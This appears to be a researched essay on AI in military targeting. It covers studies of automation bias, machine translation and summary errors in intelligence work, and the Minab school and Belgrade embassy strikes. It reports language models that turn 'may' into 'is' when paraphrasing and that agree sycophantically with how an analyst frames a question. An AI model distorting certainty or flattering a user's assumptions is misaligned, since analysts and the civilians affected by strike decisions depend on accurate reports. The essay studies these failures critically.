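Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public in 9.0%. These shares understate the problem because they include rounds where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, according to a statistical model that adjusted for differences in age, sex, attitudes to AI and skill at the task. Adjusting for skill matters because the cadets scored 77% during practice and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training explains the remaining gap but say they cannot prove it.

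They also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. Those figures are probably too high. The analysis was meant to cover rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and four of the nine equally likely conditions included AI advice, so only about 524 rounds would have had any AI advice. The analysis includes 516 rounds, so it seems to count cadets as rejecting the advice when they were right, learned that the AI agreed and kept their answer.

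Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a good sign, but it is worrying if such descriptions are unreliable. In the experiment, the advice was by design wrong equally often under both descriptions. In real offices, the description may be missing or wrong. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. Kahn and colleagues also warn that if standing orders require staff to trust a system more than is warranted, errors will follow even if no individual is biased.

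An Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, found even less influence from AI. In 2024, the researchers showed trainee officers video clips and asked them to shoot only at people with hostile intent. Some clips had correct AI labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The labels made no significant difference to the 54 participants who watched clear footage. Another 27 watched blurred footage. They made fewer correct decisions (69.4%, compared with 77.6% for clear footage), but the labels still had no significant effect. With only 27 participants, the second test could have missed a moderate effect, so the study is better evidence about clear footage than about blurred footage.

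The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used something closer to a real targeting decision. It tested a replica of an AI targeting tool on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The difference was largest when the expected civilian harm was high. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is one study with clear limits.

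This is good evidence that soldiers do not simply do what the machine recommends. But their willingness to approve targets is different from their ability to tell wrong targets from valid ones. Reviewers who rejected a tenth of the software's targets at random would look sceptical, but their approvals would be no evidence that a target was valid.

### Wrong answers in fluent text

Cadets in both countries worked with short labels or recommendations about something they could see. People seem to do worse with a language model's output, which consists of sentences that often describe things the reader can't see.

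Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 3%. Another experiment offered some participants money for accuracy. Among the rest, people who could consult the AI reported an average confidence of 76 on a 100-point scale and answered correctly 10% of the time, while people who could not consult it reported an average of 30 and answered correctly 28% of the time.

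Even when the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, the rate of declining fell from 35% to 1%. The stakes were trivial and participants had no film to check, so the exact numbers won't carry over to an intelligence staff. The direction of the effect still matters for targeting, because much of the value of vetting comes from someone saying that the evidence is not good enough. If the model always gives an answer, people may say this less often, even though they are still allowed to.

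Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a similar pattern with reasoning puzzles. They secretly controlled whether a chatbot gave right or wrong answers to 1,372 participants, who could choose to consult it. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than for people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it made people more confident even after errors. Participants accepted its wrong answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. That rate happens to match the one for hurried reviewers in the calculation above, but these participants were members of the public solving puzzles.

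Experience helps people catch wrong suggestions, but experts still miss many. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologists could see the mammogram throughout, so access to the evidence was not enough to prevent these errors.

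It is less clear that fluent prose is to blame. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports some contrary evidence from ordinary work. In its trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists, the researchers could not tell from physicians' notes which physicians had received the chatbot's help. But these physicians could question and examine the patients themselves, and the person who approves a strike can rarely do anything similar.

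### Rejecting good advice

Rejecting a model's correct advice can be as harmful as accepting its mistakes. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without one 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Access to the model hardly helped, presumably because the physicians did not know when to follow its advice.

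In targeting, the harm done by wrongly rejecting a model's advice depends on what the advice was. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a nomination, a valid target survives and the staff can return to it later, but if the reviewer wrongly dismisses a warning, for example that half of the cold store holds food for the market, civilians may die. The Vincennes crew made the second kind of mistake. The reluctance in the Israeli experiment concerned approving strikes, so it doesn't show how those soldiers would treat software that advised them to hold fire. An office could reasonably ask for much stronger evidence before accepting a model's nomination than before acting on its warning.

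Attitudes also change with use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of judges in Kentucky who at first adjusted to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. A single laboratory session can't show whether a targeting staff would come to rely on the machine more or less over a long campaign.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer who is competent today may not remain so. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy in which physicians who repeatedly deferred to AI became worse at diagnosing without it. Similar losses could occur in intelligence work, because language models take over the tasks on which analysts learn their trade. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal, lists summarising, translating and generating hypotheses among the things these models now do. If junior linguists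 only correct machine translations, in ten years their office may have few people who can hear that a word on a bad phone line is ambiguous.

Ethicists also worry about "moral deskilling", in which people who make fewer hard decisions become worse at making them. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a related concern, that soldiers who can blame the software will take less care to prevent mistakes. Both fears are reasonable but have much less experimental support than the loss of diagnostic skill.

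Armies could check whether staff are keeping their skills by regularly testing them without the tool. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to maintain users' skills or monitor AI's effects on them. A former official it interviewed thought the urgency of deployment might be the reason.

### What reduces over-reliance

Making people think before they accept the machine's answer is one of the best-supported measures. An interface can, for example, ask for the user's own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues found in experiments that such measures reduced over-reliance, but users liked them less than easier interfaces, as *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes. All participants in the West Point study answered before they saw any advice, which may be one reason so few cadets were misled by it. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much answering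 first helped.

If analysts must judge first, a summary of 40 reports saves them no time, because they have to read the reports before seeing it. A staff could limit the rule to the few facts on which a target depends, such as what the building is used for now, and let the model do the rest.

Showing sources seems to work better than showing explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Sources help only if they are up to date and people open them. The medical review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in bad advice. It adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

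In the Israeli experiments, the problem was instead that people were more reluctant to approve recommendations from an AI than from a human. More detailed information removed this gap by making people readier to approve, and the researchers say it also encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Such explanations could be useful in an office that distrusts a reliable tool, but dangerous in one that already trusts an unreliable tool.

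A clearer display of the machine's work can also make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people checking the work of AI agents missed small but important errors. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident. Users would probably have rated it a success in a survey, but it had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

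Rewards for accuracy help a little. Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants for right answers, fined them for wrong ones and reminded them of this before every question. With these incentives, participants who had AI answered "I don't know" 8% of the time, up from 2%, while those with the same incentives but no AI did so 41% of the time. Shaw and Nave's rewards and feedback also reduced the problem without removing it.

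Workload limits are necessary, as the calculation above shows, but they may not be enough. Wrong answers from Shaw and Nave's chatbot reduced participants' accuracy whether or not they were under time pressure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends managing workload alongside other measures, including written reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and audits of a sample of approvals.

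Planting errors mainly measures the share that reviewers catch, and whether it also keeps them alert is a separate question. An office could slip 20 files with known mistakes into the queue over a month, with a safeguard to keep them off any live strike list. A reviewer who caught 16 would clearly be reviewing differently from one who caught four, even though their ordinary approval rates might be almost identical. Some of the mistakes would have to be in the underlying records, or the exercise would not test for the errors that reviewers are least able to catch.

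Of these remedies, explanations have had the largest test in a military targeting setting. The evidence for having reviewers judge first and for clickable sources comes mainly from studies of civilians. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on human oversight use artificial checking tasks. Even the better-supported measures therefore need trials with real targeting staffs, realistic files and a known number of errors.

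## Reading, translating and summarising intelligence

Before anyone opens a file on a building, people have to find, translate and read the reports about it. These include intercepted calls, captured documents, informants' accounts, news articles and older assessments. A linguist judges what a speaker meant, and an analyst judges which reports matter, how far to trust them and whether they agree. Mistakes at this stage carry over into every later step.

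The main argument for using language models is that there is too much material for people to read. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some US drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to CSIS. Computer vision can help with video, but there is also too much text and speech. Intercepts sometimes overwhelmed the analysts of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, according to a 2024 Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald. Drew Cukor's figure of 97% of staff time spent gathering data is one person's estimate, but even if the true share were 70%, software that halved it would more than double the time left for analysis.

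In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) tested AI tools for intelligence analysis with 29 German soldiers. The soldiers had 30 minutes to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria, using 50 news articles that partly contradicted each other. Fourteen had AI search, automatic summaries and labels for names and places, and the other 15 had keyword search. The AI group scored 18.2 points on average and the keyword group 11.5. The AI group's probability estimates were also closer to those of experienced analysts. The clearest gains were on questions with short factual answers. On questions that needed an argument, the difference was not statistically significant, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate benefit. One of the researchers worked for the AI company Aleph Alpha.

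### Finding the right reports

Search already works well on similar material. *GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues, 2026) tested search systems on nearly 5,000 questions about 415 public reports on subjects such as armed conflict, sanctions and cyber threats. The best systems found a passage from the right report among their first ten results for about 97% of questions. A conventional keyword search did as well as the best newer methods.

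The test was easier than real intelligence work because a model wrote the questions from the reports, so every question had an answer in the collection and probably shared names and terms with that answer. In real work, the answer to an analyst's question about a depot may be in a phone call where a driver complains about "the usual place", which shares no words with the question.

Finding every relevant passage is harder than finding some of them, and a missed passage may contradict the ones found. The keyword search missed 11% of the passages that the reference answers relied on for factual questions, and 22% for questions about risks.

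A search tool also cannot return a document that nobody has connected to it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined ammunition resupply and the planning of air missions, and found that much of the necessary data existed only in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. If intelligence files are similar, an empty search result could mean that no report exists or that one exists only on a colleague's computer.

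### From a recording to a sentence

Before an analyst can search an intercepted call, software usually transcribes the speech and then translates the text, and both steps can introduce errors. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, report that OpenAI has acknowledged that its transcription model, Whisper, can produce words that nobody said. An Israeli intelligence officer told them he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. His account doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

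The Israeli military said that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target, according to the Irish Examiner's *US-made AI empowers Israel’s warfare*, a fuller version of the same investigation. This rule can catch a translation that makes an innocent call look suspicious, but not one that makes an important call look innocent, because nobody selects that call for review.

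Slang and code words cause errors of both kinds. The Washington Post reported that an internal Israeli audit found some Arabic-language tools failed to understand key slang. Hamas members often used "batikh" ("watermelon") to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish these calls from conversations about fruit. "Watermelon" is a correct translation, so checking it against a dictionary would not help. A linguist needs to know who is talking and what they have said before. Unit 8200 cut its Arabic specialists while it hired engineers, which left fewer people who could make that judgment.

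Most of the tools in that account are older than today's language models, which may handle slang better. Unit 8200 has since trained a chatbot on 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from surveillance, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. Training on real conversations should help with dialect, but it should help less with codes, which speakers can change whenever they suspect someone is listening.

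Language models typically perform best in English, so a good score in English is weak evidence of accuracy in a dialect with few written examples. An army would need to measure the error rate separately for each language and dialect, using recordings that its linguists had already translated. The sample should include calls that the software had marked as unimportant.

### Names, places and dates

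Extracting names and places looks like clerical work, and many mistakes are easy to see. The German tool sometimes labelled people as places, so three participants stopped using its labels. But its search function matched two spellings of the Syrian airfield Al Shayrat, which a keyword search could have missed.

Attaching correct information to the wrong person is a more dangerous error. The Israeli officer described a case in which the system misidentified a list of high school students as potential militants, even though every name may have been spelled correctly.

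Situation reports written by language models tend to leave out dates and sources. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 121 situation reports by humanitarian organisations with 261 that language models wrote from social media posts about the same five disasters. On Cyclone Idai, the best set of machine reports covered the expected topics about as fully as the human reports, scoring 0.827 out of 1 against 0.821. But in every comparison, the machine reports were less likely to give details such as the date, the issuing organisation and its authority. For the three disasters with the most human reports, the machine reports also contained only 5% to 11% of the figures that officials published on the same day.

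This was due mainly to the posts rather than the models, because the posts lacked most of the official figures and had no issuing organisation to name. The result is still a reason to be wary of reports that look finished. An office can avoid part of the problem by using ordinary software, rather than the model, to copy the date and source from each record into the summary.

### How a caveat disappears

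In an invented case, an informant's report about a veterinary clinic passes through two rounds of summary.

| Stage | Text | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Informant report, 9 March | "A shopkeeper, reporting for the first time, heard from a cousin that men who may belong to the brigade slept at the veterinary clinic in early March." | |
| Allied service's report, 12 March | "Local contacts report brigade men at the veterinary clinic." | It comes from the same shopkeeper but does not mention this |
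| First summary | "Two reports place brigade members at the veterinary clinic in March." | The hearsay and the "may" are gone, and one source looks like two |
| Second summary | "The brigade uses the veterinary clinic as quarters." | The date is gone, and a few nights have become a permanent use |

Someone who checked the second summary only against the first would see a slightly firmer sentence about the same place and people. The word "may" and the mention of the cousin appear only in the informant's report. Even with that report, the checker could not tell that both accounts came from the shopkeeper unless the allied service had supplied a reference number for its source.

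Counting the shopkeeper twice can greatly distort the analyst's estimate. Suppose the analyst first thought there was a 10% chance that the brigade was using the clinic, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that such a report is four times as likely if the brigade is there as if it is not. One report raises the odds to 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. Two independent reports raise them to 16 to 9, or 64%, which moves the claim from "unlikely" to "likely" on NATO's scale for intelligence assessments. If the second report only repeats the first, the chance is still 31%.

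Language models often change how certain a claim sounds, for example by turning "may" into "is". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and chest X-ray reports. Another model judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original, and they compared its judgments with those of 129 people. The five models changed the certainty of 24% to 38% of the X-ray sentences they paraphrased, and of up to 75% of the scientific findings they rewrote as news. Most of them strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. Repeated paraphrasing can make this worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

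The X-ray results probably apply to intelligence better than the news results do. A radiologist, like an intelligence analyst, describes one case and uses words such as "may" deliberately. But the researchers chose half of the X-ray sentences because they contained such words. When models rewrote whole X-ray reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of sentences, although the researchers have not fully validated that measurement. At 3%, a 40-sentence report would contain about one changed sentence, and the reader would not know which.

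Human writers lose caveats too. Belem and colleagues found a change in certainty in 24% of journalists' versions of the same scientific findings, compared with 44% to 75% of the models' news versions. The comparison is rough because the journalists were not following the same instructions, but it suggests that an office should measure how often its human summaries change certainty before deciding how much worse the machine's are.

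Telling the models to preserve meaning and certainty and to add nothing unsupported helped somewhat. The share of scientific paraphrases with changed certainty fell from 51% to 40%, and increases no longer outnumbered decreases. That overall balance doesn't help an analyst whose one sentence about a clinic has become more certain than the source. Larger models did not consistently do better. Models released since then may change certainty less often.

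Results from one test are a poor guide to results from another. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that several Claude models did not make conclusions significantly broader than the original abstracts, but in a different test a later Claude model changed the certainty of 75% of the findings it rewrote as news. The 2025 test also found far fewer overgeneralised conclusions when the researchers turned off most of the randomness in the models' output, whereas Belem and colleagues found more distortion under similar settings. The 2025 test measured how widely a conclusion applied, while Belem and colleagues measured how sure it sounded. An office that chose its settings based on one test could worsen the problem measured by the other.

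Summaries of raw intercepts may be especially likely to lose caveats. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summarising transcripts of Japanese medical videos tended to remove conversational hedges, while more formal expressions of doubt became relatively more prominent. People on the phone express doubt with phrases like "I think" and "or something" more often than with formal ones like "with moderate confidence". A simple program can flag a summary that omits a standard phrase such as "likely", but it could not easily identify which hesitations in a phone call matter.

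### Answers that follow the question

Many analysts will ask a question instead of reading a summary. Solopova and colleagues tested how well six models answered questions when given the right passages, which separated answering from search. Even the best model gave flawed answers to 28% of factual questions, 47% of questions that required an inference and 70% of questions about risk. Some of these flaws were minor, and the risk figure comes from only about ten questions. The models were open-weight and well behind the current best. The drop in accuracy from facts to inferences is more informative than the exact rates, and it matches the pattern among the German soldiers.

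An answer can cite a passage that does not support it. The model that wrote the benchmark's reference answers had to stick to the retrieved passages and cite them, but a second model judged 8% of the answers clearly unfaithful to those passages.

The wording of a question can also influence the answer. Suppose an analyst asks, "What evidence is there that the brigade uses the clinic?" The search will tend to return reports that mention the brigade and miss one about farmers bringing in sick goats. The model may then make this worse through sycophancy, a tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) argues that if reframing the same problem changes the conclusion, something other than the evidence is influencing it.

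An analyst can test for this by also asking what evidence there is that the clinic is still treating animals. If the model confidently supports both possibilities, the analyst can put little weight on either answer before checking the reports. A better first question would have been "Who has used the clinic since January?"

General tests of summarising and question answering are not enough to show whether a tool is ready for intelligence work. *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that intelligence work differs from ordinary use in more than its stakes. For example, sources may be lying, and several reports may share a hidden origin. The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) found no study in which a language model fully met the standard for verified intelligence, which requires traceable claims, calibrated confidence, visible disagreements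 between sources and a check by an analyst. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing treats the matter as an open research question.

### Who chooses what gets read

The strongest objection to this use of language models is that selecting what an analyst reads influences the decision, even if every summary is accurate and the model recommends nothing. If a search misses the trader's website, for example, the lawyer and the commander may never learn about the food in the cold store. Pfaff argues that generative AI affects how analysts frame a problem before they analyse it, and may draw them towards the most common interpretation.

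Israeli experience offers some support. Former officials told the Washington Post that Unit 8200's reports to senior commanders did not distinguish findings by software from findings by people. One doubted that even the person preparing a report knew the difference. Two former commanders partly blamed the unit's focus on AI for Israel's failure to anticipate the attack of 7 October 2023. An experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans but could not get a meeting with the unit's leaders in time. However, these critics were explaining a disaster after it happened, and organisations that don't use AI can also ignore their analysts.

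Before language models, people also selected material through keyword lists, supervisors' interests and whatever was on top of the pile. A model may well choose better. But when several analysts read different parts of the pile, one may notice what another misses, whereas analysts who all use the same model can all miss the same report. Pfaff recommends using several models alongside human judgment, which would help as long as the models do not share weaknesses.

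An office can estimate how many important reports its search misses by checking a random sample of the ones left out. Suppose a system selects 100 of 10,000 reports for analysts, and someone then reads 100 of the other 9,900, chosen at random, and finds three that mattered. The best estimate is that the system missed about 300, although with such a small sample the true number could be anywhere from about 60 to 840. A commander would learn more from even this rough estimate than from a list of the reports the system found.

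### What an analyst can hand over

These tasks differ most on one of the five tests for judgment, the reviewer's access to independent evidence. The verdicts below assume that the reviewer has time to check the output, can reject it and records what they opened.

| Task | What the reviewer needs | What could still go wrong | Does a person still judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with links to originals | The reports themselves | Relevant reports that the search missed | Yes, if someone regularly samples the rest |
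| Extracting names and places | The sentence each one came from | Two people with the same name | Yes, for one entry at a time |
| Translation | The recording and a competent linguist | Calls that looked unimportant in translation | Yes for calls the linguist hears, otherwise no |
| Factual answer with quoted passages | The passages in context | Contrary evidence that the search missed | Yes, if the reviewer opens them |
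| Assessment of intentions or risk | All the important evidence, and time to form a view | A persuasive argument from partial evidence | Only if the analyst reaches their own view first |
| Summary that replaces the originals | Nothing independent is available | Any of the losses above | No |

A search saves most of the reading time even if the analyst opens the originals it finds. At three minutes each, 400 reports take 20 hours to read. If a search narrows them down to 12, reading those takes 36 minutes. Replacing the 12 with a summary would save about another half-hour, but the analyst could no longer notice that the summary had left out the cousin, the "may" and the date.

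An AI summary can help an analyst decide which report to open first. But if someone copies a sentence from the summary into a target file, the next reader may take it for a person's finding. Pfaff recommends marking what AI contributed and describing the prompts used. For targeting, the mark and a link to the original report would have to stay with the sentence in any file or briefing it is copied into.

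## Building and checking the target file

An analyst who decides that a building matters to the enemy opens a file on it. The first entries are a reference number, a name, coordinates and a code for the building's function. US staffs use a "basic encyclopedia" number, which links the building to a database of potential targets that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Analysts then add pictures, a description, and an account of how the enemy uses the building and how losing it would harm the enemy. Weapons specialists later add the exact points to hit.

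Vetting tests that description, but validation mostly takes it as given, so a wrong description can pass validation. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists safeguards that US forces had adopted in recent years: using several sources of intelligence, having teams advise on the civilian surroundings, and confirming that a target is lawful before approving a strike. Each works only if someone looks at information other than the existing entry.

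Staff check the target's coordinates against the no-strike list, a register of protected places. If nothing matches, they can't tell from the result whether no protected place is there or nobody has listed it. A building also keeps its military code until someone changes it, so failing to update either the list or the code puts civilians at risk.

### Why old entries survive

The main US target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one. In the mid-2010s, some target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

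Even a well-run office would struggle to keep its target entries current. Suppose a database holds 20,000 fixed sites and the staff can properly recheck ten each working day. At 2,500 a year, a full round would take eight years, and the average entry would have last been checked about four years ago. These numbers are invented, but any office with far more sites than analysts faces the same problem.

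There are also too few people who know the work. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, told the Associated Press that staff knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the responsible office.

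An analyst can review an entry, see nothing wrong, and give it a new review date without updating the old picture in it. The next reader may then assume that the recent date refers to the evidence.

### The school in Minab

The building that became the Shajarah Tayyebeh school was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's parallel military force. Satellite images from 2013 show it and the base in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), the Turkish news site Harici's summary of a CNN report. A 2018 image showed a football pitch and rows marked out for assembly. An image from December 2025, two months before the strike, showed dozens of children playing in the yard.

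The DIA's data still listed the building as part of the base. In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site appeared to have become a school and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the target database. Others reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody updated the database. This account comes from press reports cited in a letter to Hegseth from two dozen Democratic senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). A US official told AP much the same, adding that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

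The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that staff used seven-year-old imagery. That would date it to about 2019, after the fence, the pitch and the painted walls had appeared. If the Times is right, staff might have noticed these changes without newer pictures, by carefully comparing the ones they used with one from 2013.

According to Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same CNN report, Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers to supply targets quickly in the last days before the war and for weeks afterwards. Analysts had thousands of records to update, and began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that could threaten US forces soonest. Fixed sites came later, and some entries were more than ten years old when the war began. The base in Minab was therefore not rechecked, although it was a high enough priority to strike on the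 first day.

Both MIDB and MARS displayed warnings that staff had to update the information before using it, and a target could go on a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. CNN's three sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. Cohen repeated this later that month in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. These are anonymous accounts of an unpublished inquiry, but they are specific, and the Pentagon has not offered another version.

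Time pressure explains only part of this. The senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, and the database entry had been wrong for about a decade. It is also unclear whether anyone asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this optional step on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. But CNN's sources described intelligence that "needed to be re-vetted", which suggests that any earlier vetting of some targets was out of date.

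The New York Times (2026) reported that officers at Central Command used the DIA's data to create the coordinates for the strike. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. on Saturday 28 February, a school day. According to AP's reconstruction, teachers in Minab called parents on landlines to ask them to collect their children, and Iran's state media announced at 10:15 that all schools were closed. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, aged six and seven, who said their own father was on the way. He heard the explosions ten minutes after leaving the school.

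Counts of the dead differ. Airwars, a London group that investigates civilian casualties, identified 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 school staff, and puts the total between 157 and 168. The senators cite reports of about 120 children and at least 175 people in all. Cohen attributes a count of 168 children and 14 adults to Iranian state media, but AP reports that state media gave 168 as the total. A count of 168 children seems too high given Airwars' list of names, and some outlets may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

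### What part AI played

In September 2026, Bloomberg published an account of the unreleased Pentagon review of a strike on an Iranian school, based on officials involved in the review. According to the summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the review found that old intelligence, old imagery, cuts to civilian-protection staff and over-reliance on AI all contributed. The commentary's headline goes further than these findings, in which AI is one of several causes. Maven had cut the time staff needed to build and vet proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

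Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for identifying deficiencies in it, and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. This is a reasonable account of where the wrong entry came from, but it does not explain why people who used the software every day expected it to catch such an entry. The company may never have promised such a check, but staff who believe the software checks the data may stop checking it themselves.

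*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news outlet Semafor in March, had already blamed human error. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that the base probably came from a list of fixed targets that the United States had compiled over decades. They said AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. Analysts had either missed the changes in the satellite images and the public information about the school, or failed to add that information to the database. RUSI also calls the strike a human error, caused by a lack of diligence with historical data.

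The human-error account convincingly explains how the school got a military label. The label was already wrong in 2016, before Project Maven existed, and a person who noticed the mistake in 2019 could not get the correction to the people who needed it. But the account does not settle whether AI weakened the checks that should have caught the mistake in 2026. Albergotti himself reports that the more immediate worry was whether reviewers could keep up with software that compiles targets faster than ever. His article also appeared six months before Bloomberg reported what Central Command's staff expected of Maven.

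Accounts of how the site got onto the strike list are harder to reconcile. Albergotti's sources point to the old list of fixed targets. Klare describes a preliminary assessment that the site was added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but also quotes officials who told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. Both accounts could describe parts of the same process if the software drew the site from the old list. None of this establishes that a language model read or wrote anything about the school.

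CNN's sources say commanders bypassed warnings, while Bloomberg's say staff were waiting for a warning that never came. Both accounts can be true if the warnings appeared in the databases but Maven did not pass them on, or if the commanders who saw them were not the staff relying on Maven. A better checker would help staff who received no warning, but would do little to stop a commander from overriding one.

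It is also uncertain whether the school would have survived without Maven. The database entry would have been just as wrong, but a slower force could not have struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day. It might have left a low-priority naval base for later, when somebody might have looked again. The available evidence supports, at most, the criticism that Maven made a human error easier to act on and, for some staff, easier to overlook.

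### The embassy in Belgrade

A similar failure happened in 1999 without any AI. On 7 May, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 metres away. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, explained the mistake to the House intelligence committee that July.

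The CIA had the arms agency's street address but needed coordinates. Its staff consulted three maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997, none of which showed the agency's building or the embassy's current location. An officer then estimated where the building stood by comparing addresses on nearby streets, a technique soldiers use to find their way on land. Nobody who reviewed the target noticed the flaw in this method, which Tenet told the committee was quite unsuitable for aiming precision weapons.

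The no-strike check failed too. Staff searched several databases for an embassy, hospital or other protected place at the coordinates. The Chinese embassy had moved there in 1996, but the databases still listed its old address in another part of the city, although American officials had visited the new building. The check therefore missed the embassy. An intelligence officer who suspected that the location was wrong raised the question with colleagues, but no one stopped the strike.

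In Belgrade, the file gave the wrong location for a real military target. In Minab, the coordinates fell on the intended building, but its description was years out of date. In both cases, someone in the US government had the correct information, but the records that reviewers consulted did not include it. More time for review therefore helps only if reviewers use it to consult a different source. The CIA had about three weeks between preparing the Belgrade target and the strike, so haste is not a good explanation for that error.

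The Belgrade strike shows that stale data and weak review can lead a military to bomb the wrong building even when no software is speeding up the work. Maven may still have caused harm in Iran, but Belgrade gives a reason to doubt that removing AI would fix the problem, and to ask whether a model could have found what the reviewers missed.

### Drafting a file and trying to disqualify it

A language model can draft a target file in seconds from the database entry, the reports and the coordinates. This saves typing, and an analyst can check the draft against the records. The risk is that the draft can make old information look current. Suppose a record lists a walled site as a naval supply store, and the last picture of it dates from 2014. The model writes, "The site serves as a naval supply store supporting coastal patrols." A reader could take this as a recent finding because the sentence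 is in the present tense and the document carries today's date.

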